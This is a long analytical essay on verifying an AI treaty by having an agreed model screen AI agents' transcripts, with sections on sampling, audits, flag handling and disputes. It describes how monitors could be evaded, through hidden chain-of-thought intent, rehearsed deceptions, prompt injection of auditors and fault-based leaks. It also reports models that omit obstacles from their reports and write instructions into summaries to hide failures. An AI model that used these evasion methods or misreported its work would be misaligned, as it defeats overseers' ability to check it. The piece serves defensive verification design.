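Scher and Thiergart expect cheats to use the same tactic with hardware. If an agreement bans large training runs, a cheat will probably spread a large run across many small sites, so inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

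The host can also keep the incriminating part out of the transcripts. Engineers might design the method in a meeting, write the central code by hand, and give agents only the harmless parts. Some of this may not break the agreement, which restricts automated research but not human research. However, experiments need chips even when humans design them. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, inspectors rerun some of the declared work, and the operator shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation.

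Accounting for chip-hours works better against large projects than small ones. A site with 10,000 chips has about 21.9 million chip-hours in a quarter. If the site can account for 99% of them from its records, about 219,000 remain, enough for 12 test runs of 71 hours each on 256 chips. To close that gap, the site would have to account for nearly every idle hour and failed job, which would be a real burden on lawful work.

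The remaining risk is the volume of transcripts. Suppose the agreed model catches 95% of prohibited transcripts and wrongly flags 1% of lawful ones. In the running example, about one flag in 12 is then correct. If the host's agents produce ten million lawful transcripts instead of one million, and the number of prohibited ones stays the same, only about one flag in 106 is correct, and inspectors may stop taking flags seriously. This could happen without the host intending it, because agents get cheaper every year and the host may simply run more of them.

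Very long transcripts cause a similar problem, because one important command can sit among thousands of routine ones. The model could read a long transcript in sections and keep the most serious label from any section, but errors would then accumulate. With a 1% false-alarm rate per section, a lawful transcript of 20 sections has about an 18% chance of being wrongly flagged.

The agreement could make the host pay for all the reading, which would remove the financial reason to flood the system. Inspectors could also start with flags on work that used the most chips, since producing text takes far less computing than running experiments. However, they would then review prohibited planning and design last, because that work uses few chips.

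### What agents leave out of their reasoning

A transcript may include the agent's chain of thought, the text a model writes while working out what to do. Agents often state their purpose most openly there. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reported that models planning to cheat on a coding task sometimes wrote "Let's hack". When researchers penalised such thoughts in training, most of the cheating continued and the models learned to hide their intent. A host could therefore produce agents with clean reasoning text by penalising the thoughts inspectors object to, without ordering the agents to deceive anyone.

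OpenAI reported in September 2026 that evidence from models' chains of thought was getting weaker. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), Astra can control its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to put incriminating information there. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* gives figures from more than 13,000 tasks in which OpenAI asked models to change how they reasoned. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. Some successful simulated attacks contained only tool calls and no reasoning text.

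In one of OpenAI's tests, telling Astra that someone was monitoring its chain of thought also made it write a shorter one, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026). Under a treaty, the agents would probably already know about the monitoring, since a public agreement would appear in their training text. Long written reasoning is also becoming less necessary. The UK AI Security Institute found that Astra could solve, without writing out any reasoning, mathematical problems that take an expert about half an hour, according to the news site Transformer.

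OpenAI said that most of these findings come from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke security and safety limits less often than Sol overall. It also saw no sign of messages hidden inside ordinary-looking text. Still, the trend seems to be continuing. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as saying that the next version evades such monitoring better in some tests and more often omits known obstacles when reporting its work.

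Reasoning text is still useful. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who led an outside investigation of OpenAI's agents, said the investigation would have been much harder without it. The agreed model should treat an admission in the chain of thought as strong evidence of prohibited work, but clean or missing reasoning as hardly evidence of anything. Tool calls are a better basis for the label because an agent can't edit a program or start a training run without them.

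The parties could also require hosts to use agents that reason in readable text, which the working draft on verifying AI compute gives as an example of a possible treaty rule. After the reports about Astra's design, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, called for an industry-wide standard on monitoring chains of thought, according to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI’s Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026). If readable reasoning were required, hosts would have to give up designs that may be more efficient, and the text could still be incomplete.

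### Making rehearsal harder

Most of these deceptions work far better if the host can test them on the model that will read its transcripts. The parties can make this harder by having the host commit to the transcripts before anyone knows which model will read them. They might certify five models, wait until the host has handed over its commitments for the quarter, and then pick one of the models with a random number that both sides helped to generate.

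If one of five models is chosen at random each quarter and the host has a trick that fools three of them, the trick has a 60% chance of working in one quarter and about a 13% chance (0.6⁴) of working in four in a row. A single failure could expose the host. However, the parties would have to certify five models instead of one, and changes in the totals between quarters would partly reflect the change of model. Random selection also helps less if one trick works on all five.

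The verifier could instead reveal a completely new model after receiving the commitments. But the host would want months to check it for leaks, so each quarter's report would arrive late.

### Deception that leaves signed evidence

Prompt injection can't be ruled out, so Rowstron relies on the evidence an injection leaves. The host commits to its files before the session starts, so it can't adapt its text to the auditor's questions. A planted passage can influence the auditor only if the auditor reads the file that contains it, which adds an entry to a hash chain that both sides sign. A host that obtains a clean result by deception has therefore signed a record of the file that produced it.

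Rowstron concedes that the host may still get its clean result, but considers this acceptable for many uses because a suspicious verifier can turn to the courts or a contract. The verifier can also ask the auditor whether the files contain any sign of prompt injection, though a model already misled by an injection may give the wrong answer again. Rowstron believes a dishonest host would probably be caught. The published audits don't test this, since they used Rowstron's own code and public code whose authors had no reason to mislead an auditor.

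The argument is strongest for text plainly written to influence a reader, because the host would find it hard to explain away. It is weaker for misleading names, because the host can claim it honestly regarded the work as maintenance. It does not apply to work that never entered the files, because the host has signed nothing about that work.

A signature also doesn't give the verifier the text, which stays with the host. To check the originals, someone has to become suspicious and have the right to demand them. The agreement has to treat a missing file as a violation, because otherwise the host could destroy the evidence and blame a disk failure.

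Even with the file, the verifier may be unable to prove intent, because an agent could have copied the passage from a web page. The working draft warns that cheating is less risky for those who can pass anomalies off as malfunctions, but that a verifier who treats every fault as cheating will soon destroy the agreement. Signing carries more risk for a company than for a state, because a court can fine a company.

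The draft borrows a rule from cryptography that cheating isn't worthwhile if the chance of detection times the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain. If a prohibited project is worth 100 to the host and the host would lose 500 if exposed, the chance of exposure has to be above 20% to deter it. If exposure would come only after four years, and the host therefore counts the loss at half, the chance has to be above 40%. A host that expects the project to give it a decisive lead within a year may not care about exposure at all.

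Signed evidence can deter a host that fears later discovery, but it doesn't ensure that a report is correct when the verifier receives it. A verifier that receives a false report of 0 prohibited transcripts will act on it, perhaps by slowing its own research while the other side moves ahead.

### Rereading old records with newer models

Rowstron's argument doesn't explain how anyone would discover the deception. Cankaya partly answers this by pointing out that verifiers can reread old records with newer software. A host can secretly test its tricks on a copy of the current system, but not on software that doesn't exist yet. The deception in a transcript is fixed once the host commits to it, while the software used to reread it improves.

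If each new model has a 30% chance of detecting a trick that fooled all the earlier ones, the chance of discovery after five models is about 83% (1 − 0.7⁵). The real figure would be lower if the models tend to miss the same tricks, but even a moderate chance per model could push the total above the 20% or 40% in the example.

In the running example, rereading five years of records would mean processing 20 million transcripts. At 45 seconds each, this would take 100 copies of a model about 104 days, so the verifier would probably reread only a random sample and the work that used the most chips. Newer models would also flag some lawful old work, and the engineers who could have explained it may have left. The parties would therefore need to limit how old a transcript can be and still be flagged, and the host would know that a deception could no longer be flagged after that limit.

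Later readers of the record might recognise a false description, a planted instruction or a project split into parts that the first model missed, but they can't recover a design meeting that nobody recorded. They may also discover a violation long after it happened. If a reader in 2031 exposes a prohibited training method that the host developed in 2027, the host will have had four years to use it. The penalty therefore has to be large enough to matter after such a delay, and the parties would have to agree on it before anyone knows which of them will need to invoke it.

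## Checking what the model left out

Newer models may expose a false report when they reread old records, but the verifier has to act on this quarter's report now. A report can be wrong because the agreed model invented something or left something out. Inventions are easier to check because a checker can search the transcript for support for a doubtful sentence, while an omission leaves no sentence to look up. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) note in *COVERAGE-TRACE* that every line of a summary can be true to the source while the summary omits a decision or condition that changes the meaning.

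Suppose the agreed model labels all 1,000 prohibited transcripts in the running example as permitted. The verifier then receives totals of 0 prohibited and 1,000,000 permitted, the same totals it would receive from an honest host with no prohibited project. To tell the two hosts apart, someone has to recheck the transcripts or find evidence outside them.

### What AI summaries omit and invent

Nobody appears to have published measurements of what reports written for a treaty verifier leave out. The closest measurements come from summaries that agents write for themselves. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a long run nears that limit, the software prompts the model to summarize its work, discards the earlier history and lets the agent continue from the summary, a process called compaction.

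In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) examined 44 real coding sessions that included a compaction. One language model listed the 269 constraints that users had stated beforehand, and another checked which of them appeared in the next summary. The summaries left out 19% of the constraints overall. They left out 6.2% of requirements for the product, but 35.9% of instructions about how to work and 36.8% of instructions about what not to do or touch. Salle and colleagues suspect that a model keeps what it needs to continue the task, and that this doesn't include rules about how to continue it.

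Summaries lose more information when summarization is repeated. In a programming test with three rules against cheating, the first summary was missing about one rule on average and the tenth was missing about two, even though the prompt explicitly asked for constraints. The losses varied widely between models, with Claude Opus 4.6 dropping an average of 0.5 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex dropping 2.7.

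Constraints are also more likely to be lost from longer records. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, inserted a constraint at the start of records about 100,000 tokens long, and on average only 17% of the constraints survived compaction. That average includes two simple methods that kept none. With records of 10,000 tokens, retention reached about 90% in one of the three settings. Telling the summarizer to look out for constraints helped, but retention in the hardest setting stayed below 40%. A separate extractor that only collected constraints kept 90% in that setting.

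All these summaries were notes for an agent continuing its own work, and Wang and colleagues mostly used fairly small models. A model reading for a verifier with a precise rubric should omit less. The results still suggest that a treaty should require the host to keep the full history of every run, because the text an agent works from after a compaction may no longer contain its original instructions. They also suggest that the agreed model should answer several narrow questions about a long transcript instead of writing one general account. Any short records it writes to link the transcripts of a split project should answer narrow questions too.

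Invented restrictions and approvals seem rarer than omissions. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) tested two small open models on office and coding tasks with an exact list of what the agent was allowed to do. Between 1.2% and 2.4% of their summaries contained an invented restriction, and between 0.1% and 1.3% contained an invented approval. The true rates may be higher, because the checkers read only the summaries that a simple program had flagged. In one case, a colleague approved a change and withdrew the approval two steps later, but the summary presented the approval as still valid under a condition. An honest agent can therefore write a false approval into its own transcript, which is another reason for the rubric to ignore such claims. Chu also cites an OpenAI report on two models in training. OpenAI flagged 2.15% of one model's summaries and 0.27% of the other's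 for containing instructions to hide failures or invent missing data.

Hospitals have compared AI summaries with long records for some time. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) cite a study in which clinicians found 46 omissions and 5 inventions in 147 AI-written chart summaries. They also generated summaries of 25 hospital stays and showed two doctors the ten most likely omissions from each. At least one doctor confirmed an average of 5.6 of the ten per summary as clinically meaningful.

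Omissions are hard to check partly because experts disagree about what matters. Four language-processing experts marked the key facts in conversations for *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026). Their agreement was 0.60 on a scale (Cohen's kappa) where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Treaty parties can avoid much of this disagreement by counting only content that would change the label. A summary could then leave out the name Heron, but not the 12 test runs.

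### Four ways to audit

The verifier can look for omissions in four ways, roughly in order of how much they intrude on the host:

| Audit | Who reads the raw transcripts | What leaves the site | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted test cases | Only the agreed model | The number of planted cases caught | Violations of a kind nobody planted |
| Second model | Another approved model | The number of disagreements | Mistakes that both models make |
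| Random sample | Vetted people on site | A file number and a label | Rare violations, and any the readers don't recognise |
| Outside evidence | Nobody, at first | Totals of chip use, and what staff disclose | Small projects, and staff who keep quiet |

### Planted test cases

A verifier could test the model by adding 300 prohibited transcripts with known answers to the million it processes each quarter. Airports already test baggage screeners in a similar way, using software that inserts images of fake weapons into X-ray scans and records whether the screener notices. The acceptance tests before certification covered the agents and writing styles of that time. New planted cases show whether the frozen model still works on what the host's agents produce now.

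The report needs to count planted transcripts separately. If the model reports 290 prohibited transcripts in a quarter when 300 were planted, the verifier can't tell whether it caught 290 planted transcripts or 280 planted and 10 real ones. The computers in the guarded room could hold the list of planted transcripts and report how many the model caught, which would add only about 8 bits to the output.

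The host knows which transcripts are its own, so it will recognise planted ones. Planting transcripts therefore tests how well the model reads, but not whether the host handles its own transcripts honestly. Planted transcripts may also be easier or harder to read than real ones, unless a joint team produces them by running the host's own agents on sham projects.

As with the acceptance tests, a good score shows only that the model catches the kinds of violation someone thought to plant. It could catch all 300 planted cases and still miss all 1,000 real ones if those are of other kinds.

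### A second model over the same record

A second model could reread every transcript the first one cleared, without any person seeing the text. The parties would have to certify the second model too, and the room would need roughly twice the computing power.

Using a copy of the first model to check its work would add little. Chu used two separate runs of the same Claude model to check summaries, and they agreed closely, with kappas between 0.82 and 1.00 in the main tests. Chu then read 60 of the items without AI help, confirmed six of the seven problems that both runs had confirmed in them, and found 12 more. A second person who read 30 of the items agreed with Chu on 28. Chu concludes that close agreement between copies of one model does not show that they are accurate.

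Models from different developers give different counts. When Salle and colleagues repeated their measurement with a judge from another model family, the share of lost constraints rose from 19% to 24.5%, a difference of about 15 of the same 269 constraints.

If the errors of two models were unrelated, the parties could estimate how many prohibited transcripts both had missed. Biologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, by marking and releasing one catch and counting the marked fish in a second. Suppose the first model finds 900 prohibited transcripts, the second finds 800, and 720 are on both lists. The estimated total is 900 × 800 / 720 = 1,000. Together the models found 980, so both missed about 20.

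Real models tend to miss the same transcripts, which makes the estimate of how many are missing too low. If 780 transcripts were on both lists, the models would have found 920 together, and the formula would give a total of about 923. The verifier would conclude that only 3 were missing when the true number was 80. If both models miss the whole project, the verifier has nothing to calculate from.

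Giving the second model a different job should make shared errors less likely. The first could label each transcript while the second lists every command that changed a training procedure or launched an experiment. A simple program would then flag any transcript labeled "maintenance" that contains such commands.

Lin and colleagues used a similar method to find candidate omissions. They trained a small model on doctors' past summaries to predict which sentences of a patient's record a doctor would include. A language model then checks whether the AI summary covers the 100 highest-ranked sentences. This costs $0.03 to $0.13 per summary, or $30,000 to $130,000 per million. Doctors confirmed 5.6 omissions per summary with this method, against 3.3 when a general language model judged what was important. However, Lin and colleagues had records of 5,000 hospital stays to learn from, and a new treaty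 would have no comparable collection of past decisions.

Detectors do poorly without such guidance. Karkehabadi and colleagues tested several on 80 pairs of summaries, one containing a particular fact and the other omitting it. On their measure, guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. The best existing method they tried scored 0.640. Their own method changes the fact in the source and measures whether a language model then assigns the summary a lower probability, as it should if the summary contains the fact. This method scored between 0.764 and 0.825, but only 0.591 to 0.624 after correcting for its sensitivity to changes in wording alone. Someone must also specify which fact to look for, and in a treaty the most worrying omissions are ones that nobody has thought to list.

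### People reading a random sample

Someone who shares neither model's blind spots eventually has to read some of the originals. A sample of cleared transcripts could work as follows:

1. The host hands over commitments to all of the quarter's transcripts, and the agreed model labels them.
2. The host and the verifier each choose a secret number and exchange hashes of the numbers before revealing them. A public program combines the two numbers and uses the result to draw 3,000 file numbers from the transcripts labelled permitted.
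3. The host brings those files to a reading room on its premises, where a computer checks them against the commitments. A missing file counts as a violation.
4. Two people read each transcript separately, without seeing the model's label or each other's.
5. They record a label from the agreed list, and a third reader decides when they differ.

The first two steps must happen in that order. A random sample of 3,000 would contain about three of the 1,000 prohibited transcripts. A host that knew the sample in advance would need to falsify only those three, or could avoid giving prohibited work any of the sampled file numbers. The joint random number also protects the host, because a verifier that chose the files itself could use the audit to read whatever interested it most.

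Drawing individual transcripts is harder if the commitments come from a device on the network cables. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* explains that the hashes from its simplest device cover arbitrary pieces of traffic rather than whole files. The verifier would have to request stretches of traffic long enough to contain complete files, unless the host supplied a list of which hashes belong to which file. The verifier need not trust this list, since a false entry should show up when the computers in the guarded room reassemble the traffic.

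A person needs roughly an hour to read a transcript of 20,000 tokens, or about 15,000 words. Reading a sample of 3,000 transcripts would keep 12 people busy for about six weeks. If two people read each transcript, it would take about twelve weeks, nearly the whole quarter. The working draft recommends eliminating manual inspection wherever possible, because it takes so much work and exposes secrets.

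AI researchers are the people best able to recognise prohibited research, but also the best able to use what they read. The parties might choose researchers from third countries whom both sides have vetted. The draft suggests that a host could require inspection teams made up of people from diverse backgrounds who watch one another. In US patent cases, courts often let a company's outside experts examine a competitor's source code only on an isolated computer in a supervised room, with tight limits on copying. Courts may also bar the experts from related patent work for some time afterwards. Treaty readers could accept similar limits on later employment. They would leave phones and notes behind, and only file numbers and labels would go to the verifier.

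Such rules can't stop readers from remembering what they read, and over a year they would see about 12,000 lawful transcripts. The host could limit how much they see of the originals by having them read a redacted version first and open the original only when they can't decide on a label without it.

### What a sample can find

If a share p of the cleared transcripts is prohibited, the probability that a random sample of n contains at least one of them is about 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With 1,000 prohibited transcripts among a million, p is 0.001, and a sample of 3,000 gives 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. With only 10 prohibited transcripts, the same sample gives about 3%.

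This assumes that the readers recognise a violation when they see one. The last column shows what happens if they recognise only half:

| Prohibited transcripts among the million cleared | Chance of finding at least one | Chance if readers recognise half |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95% | 78% |
| 100 | 26% | 14% |
| 10 | 3% | 1.5% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.15% |

Sampling is therefore much better at detecting sustained programmes than isolated acts. A project that produces 100 prohibited transcripts every quarter has about a 91% chance of being discovered over two years, if readers recognise every prohibited transcript they read. An agent that runs a single forbidden experiment will almost certainly escape detection. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of 10 prohibited transcripts, people would have to read about 259,000 of the million transcripts.

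The verifier can improve its odds of finding a violation by concentrating on the transcripts where one would matter most. Suppose 5,000 of the quarter's transcripts launched jobs on more than 100 chips, including the 10 prohibited ones. Reading 1,500 of those 5,000 at random would give a 97% chance of finding at least one prohibited transcript. The verifier could spend the other half of its reading on the remaining transcripts, because a host that knew which group the readers favoured would split its jobs so that none used more than 100 chips.

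Readers are likely to miss more than the formula allows for. For part of the sample, they should also receive the linked transcripts, so that they can catch projects split among many agents. People also lose concentration when almost everything they read is lawful. Planting prohibited cases in what they read would keep them alert and measure what share they catch, which the parties could put into the formula. Treaty readers should work from unmarked text, because Chu's readers saw marks on the sentences that a program had flagged, and Chu warns that these marks may have swayed their judgement.

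### The elusion test

Lawyers have a standard version of this check. In large US lawsuits, each side may have to hand over all relevant documents from a collection too large to read, so software often does most of the sorting. To test the sorting, lawyers read a random sample of the documents the software marked as not relevant. The share of the sample that turns out to be relevant is called the elusion rate.

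For example, suppose the software selects 100,000 of a million emails, and all 100,000 are relevant. Lawyers check a sample of 3,000 from the remaining 900,000 and find 30 relevant ones. The elusion rate is 1%, so the software probably missed about 9,000 relevant emails and found about 92% of the relevant ones. Many litigants would be satisfied with that.

The elusion rate can be badly misleading when violations are rare. If the agreed model misses all 1,000 prohibited transcripts in the running example, the rate is only 0.1%, a tenth of the rate in the lawsuit. Treaty parties should therefore limit the number of violations missed rather than the rate.

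A clean sample gives this kind of limit, by the same arithmetic as in the acceptance tests. If readers find no violations in 3,000 cleared transcripts, the full million could still include almost 1,000 prohibited ones. To bring the limit down to 100, people would have to read nearly 30,000 transcripts and find no violations. The agreement would have to state how large a hidden project the parties are willing to risk missing, since that determines how many transcripts people must read.

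### Accounting for redactions

A verifier can see the blanks in redacted text but can't judge whether the host was entitled to remove the text. US courts face the same problem when someone sues the government for withheld records under the Freedom of Information Act. In *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973), a law professor had requested reports about how agencies managed their staff, and the government had withheld them with only a general explanation. A federal appeals court held that this was unfair to a requester who couldn't see the documents and left judges to search through them unaided. It required the government to provide an itemized list, now called a Vaughn index, that links each withheld part to a specific legal ground and explains why the ground applies. A judge who doubts an entry can inspect the document in private.

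The agreed model could produce a similar index for each redacted transcript. For the passage about Heron, it might look like this:

| Blank | What kind of content | Ground | Could it change the label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Name of a model | Trade secret | No |
| 2 | What the edited code does | Trade secret | Yes |
| 3–5 | Number of runs, number of chips, size of the saving | Trade secret | Yes |
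| 6–7 | Customer and date | Military | No |

Vetted readers could then compare a random sample of entries with the original text, as a judge would, starting with redactions that could change the label. If an entry reads "name of a model" but the redaction covers a command that launched a training run, the readers have found an omission.

An index can itself give away secrets. The word "military" in the last row reveals that the project has a military customer. For this reason, US agencies sometimes refuse even to confirm that a record exists. The parties could list "protected" as the only ground in the verifier's copy and show the specific grounds only to the readers on site. Like the labels, the entries should come from a fixed list.

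A more basic limitation is that an index covers only what the model marked as removed, and a summary doesn't mark what it leaves out. The parties could therefore require the model to assign each step of the transcript to a category and report how many steps are in each. For a run with 400 tool calls, the model might report 380 routine file operations, 8 code edits and 12 test runs. A simple program could check that the numbers add up to 400. The model could still mislabel a test run as a file operation, but it could no longer leave the run out of the count undetected, and a reader could check one category at a time.

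### Evidence from outside the transcripts

None of these audits can find work that was never recorded. To find such work, the verifier needs evidence that doesn't depend on the host's transcripts.

Verifiers can check for missing transcripts by comparing the transcripts with the host's records of chip use. Suppose the host's register lists 41,200 jobs in a quarter, but the transcripts account for only 40,000. Engineers may have launched the other 1,200 by hand, which the agreement might allow, or the transcripts may be missing. The verifier learns the size of the gap without reading any transcripts, and the host has to explain it. However, the comparison works only if the register is complete, and like chip-hour accounting, it misses work that used few chips.

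Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check large-scale computing, which rely on security features in the chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. The first three, which are technical, can probably be evaded until researchers make substantial progress on them. The other three need little new technology. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective for checking many kinds of claims, including claims about how a developer works. Both work less well if the people who know about a violation are loyal to the host or lie well. A state can gather intelligence without the host's consent, but third parties will find that intelligence hard to verify.

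Outside evidence can also help readers choose which transcripts to read. If a whistleblower names a project with only 10 prohibited transcripts, the readers can ask for every transcript linked to that project and read them all, rather than rely on a 3% chance. A verifier might invent a tip to get files it has no right to see, so the agreement would probably have to limit the number of requests and have a neutral panel examine the grounds for each.

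## Handling flags, false alarms and disputes

A flag is a transcript that the agreed model has labelled prohibited, and most flags will probably be wrong. Suppose the model catches 90% of the 1,000 prohibited transcripts in the running example and wrongly flags 1% of the 999,000 permitted ones. The verifier gets 900 true flags and 9,990 false ones, so about 8% of flags are right. Catching every prohibited transcript would raise this share to just 9%. Lowering the false-flag rate to 0.1% instead would raise it to about 47%, because only 999 flags would be false.

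The total number of flags is weak evidence of whether the host is cheating. An honest host with no prohibited project would get about 10,000 flags, compared with 10,890 for the host in the example. If the false-flag rate drifts between 0.9% and 1.1% as the agents' work changes, an honest host's total could range from 9,000 to 11,000.

People also can't read every flagged transcript. If two people each spent an hour on every one, the work would occupy about 45 people for the whole quarter and show them 9,990 lawful transcripts.

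### Grouping flags by project

Suppose the million transcripts belong to 1,000 projects of 1,000 transcripts each, and one project is prohibited. If false flags fall at random, each lawful project gets about 10, and almost certainly none gets more than 25. The prohibited project gets about 900 flags. The parties could agree to investigate a project only if the model flags more than a tenth of its transcripts, and they would then investigate only the prohibited project.

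False flags will cluster, because a model that misreads one transcript will often misread others like it. A lawful team that repairs training software might have most of its work flagged. If 1% of lawful projects are like this, the verifier has about ten false cases and one true one. Only 9% of the cases are true, hardly better than before, but the verifier has 11 cases to settle instead of 10,890.

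The host could also manipulate the grouping. If it scattered the 1,000 prohibited transcripts evenly over all its projects, each project would gain about one flag, which nobody would notice among the usual ten. Grouping transcripts by shared files and outputs instead of project names would make this harder. The verifier should also review a random sample of the remaining flags, since an isolated violation would never reach the threshold.

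### An escalation procedure

The 11 cases could go through five steps, each more intrusive than the one before. The deadlines are only examples.

1. **Rerun, within a day.** The computers in the guarded room check the files against the commitments and run the agreed model again. Identical runs should give identical labels, so a changed label points to a technical fault or tampering. A rerun can't correct a misjudgement.
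2. **Second model, within three days.** Another approved model rereads the whole project, preferably with a different task. A rigged or weak second model could clear everything, so a joint random draw sends one cleared case in ten to human readers anyway.
3. **Host explanation, within ten days.** The host points to records that show the work was lawful, such as a fault report that explains why an agent changed the data loader. It may use only records it committed to before the flag, because it could write a new document to suit the accusation or to mislead the model.
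4. **Vetted readers, within twenty days.** People whom both sides have approved read the project on the host's premises, starting with a redacted version.
5. **Panel, within forty-five days.** A joint or multinational panel examines whatever the readers couldn't settle and makes a ruling.

| Step | What the verifier receives | Who may end the case |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun | Whether the label held | Nobody; it ends automatically if the flag was a fault |
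| Second model | "Closed" or "open" | Nobody; it ends automatically if the model clears the project and the draw passes it over |
| Host explanation | "Supported", "contradicted" or "unsure" | The verifier, by accepting the explanation |
| Vetted readers | A label from the agreed list | The readers, if they agree the work was lawful, or the verifier, by withdrawing |
| Panel | A ruling, with reasons checked for secrets | The panel |

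The host can't end a case at any step, though it can object to a particular reader or to opening a particular passage. If the two sides can't settle an objection, it goes to the panel.

The panel could be a multinational committee like the one Scher and Thiergart proposed for flagged material, working on air-gapped machines. Members would remember what they read, so the panel should see as few cases as possible. *If you can't trust then verify*, a simplified account of Naci Cankaya's design, suggests that a neutral third party's computer inside the secure room could judge how serious an apparent violation is, or that a team of people could visit the site. Trying the computer first would expose less information.

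Mark Daley, chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, recommends a cleared or jointly trusted panel for the related job of testing how a host could evade monitoring. He warns in *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) that such a panel can't produce shared assurance unless the parties trust it with their information and trust how it describes the results. The parties would still have to choose the panel's members themselves, because cryptography can't do that for them.

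### Challenge inspections and managed access

Arms control has a procedure for suspicions that routine monitoring can't settle. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes how, under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state that suspects another of breaking the rules can request a surprise visit, called a challenge inspection. A draft AI treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), adapts the idea. If its executive council calls an inspection based on credible information, the host state must open the site within 24 hours. Meanwhile, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Both the inspected state and the state that requested the inspection must approve the inspectors, who share only information relevant to the agreement.

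A host could delete many files in 24 hours. This matters less for transcripts, since the verifier already holds commitments to them, than for equipment and records that those commitments never covered.

Managed access limits what inspectors see during a visit. The chemical weapons treaty lets a state cover equipment, remove sensitive papers and log off computers, but a state that gives less than full access must make every reasonable effort to settle the compliance concern another way. For AI developers, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests giving inspectors enough access to confirm that no unauthorised training run is under way, but not enough to see the exact tasks. That boundary is harder to draw in a transcript, because the task itself is often the evidence. The treaty is also a weaker precedent than it looks, because no state requested a challenge inspection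 in its first 25 years.

The parties would also have to agree on how many cases human readers may open. In early 1963, Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year under a proposed ban on all nuclear tests, while the US wanted seven. They needed inspections because they couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake with seismographs. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government could accept, and, as Daley points out, neither came from a technical expert. The treaty signed later that year didn't ban underground tests. If readers could open three of the 11 flagged projects, chosen at random, they would have a 27% chance of opening the prohibited one. With seven, the chance would be 64%.

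### The attribution problem

Readers who agree that a transcript is suspicious may still not know why. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* calls this the attribution problem. A failed check could come from cheating, a stray error in a computer's memory, or screening software that misclassified a borderline case. Cankaya cites the mistaken confidence about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence.

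Readers of the draft doubted that his design could cope with this. One expected AI inspectors to raise so many false alarms that a cheating host could persuade verifiers to ignore them. The reader who had objected to exact replay argued that false alarms also weaken Cankaya's case for deterrence, which is that a cheat has to stay hidden every time, while the verifier needs to catch it only once. That holds only if a flag means cheating. If false alarms are common, a host doesn't need to avoid detection. It can keep its violations few enough that the number of flags looks normal, and the verifier will learn to dismiss them. This reader also argued that the false-alarm rate limits what any escalation procedure could establish, whoever runs it, so the problem can't be left to diplomats.

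Cankaya answered these readers on other points, such as training across several data centres, but the critic complained that he hadn't addressed the false alarms. The draft partly addresses them. Under it, AI inspectors must have a low false-positive rate, tests before deployment would identify the typical causes of false alarms, and the parties would agree on a procedure that reliably ends in a finding of either technical error or malice. The draft doesn't include that procedure. Cankaya calls the meaning of "investigation" partly political and leaves it out of scope, and he lists how to satisfy both sides as an open question.

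The danger that verifiers learn to ignore flags seems manageable if they can't choose which ones to examine. In the running example, 35 flags drawn jointly at random have about a 95% chance of including a true one. Without the model's screening, people would have to examine about 3,000 randomly chosen transcripts for the same chance of finding a violation. But a small project can still hide among false alarms, much as critics fear. If only ten transcripts are prohibited and the model flags nine of them, people would have to examine about 2,800 of the roughly 10,000 flags to have a 95% chance of finding a true one. A false-flag rate of 0.1% would reduce this to about 290.

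The false-alarm rate need not limit every later step, because later steps can use different evidence. Suppose there are 900 true flags and 9,990 false ones, and each further check keeps 90% of the true flags and 10% of the false ones. One check leaves 810 true flags and 999 false ones, so 45% are right. A second leaves 729 and about 100, so 88% are right. These figures assume that each check makes different mistakes from the last, which is doubtful for two language models and more plausible for people reading the original transcripts.

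The critic's point about intent is stronger. Additional readers can establish what the agents did, but if the rule doesn't make clear whether a change counts as a repair or a new method, the host can say that it read the rule differently. The agents may also have broken the rule without anyone telling them to. Another reader noted that Cankaya's design assumes both adversaries are groups of people, and that a misaligned AI system might not care about later penalties. The finding might then reflect neither a technical error nor malice by the host.

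The parties could avoid much of this by making the host responsible for whatever its agents do, even if the host didn't intend it. The panel would then only have to decide whether prohibited work took place, and could consider intent when setting the penalty. A host that reported its agents' violation before the model flagged it might face only extra inspections. Being held responsible would be hard on honest hosts whose agents misbehave, but it would give them a reason to watch those agents closely.

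### Faults as a way to leak information

The procedure can reveal secrets. When the computers in the guarded room disagree, they release nothing, which the verifier can see. A rigged computer on the verifier's side could use this to leak a secret from the transcripts bit by bit, giving a wrong answer for a 1 and a right answer for a 0. Cankaya therefore wants the parties to agree in advance on how many faults to tolerate before investigating. They can't set the number at zero, because equipment sometimes fails without tampering.

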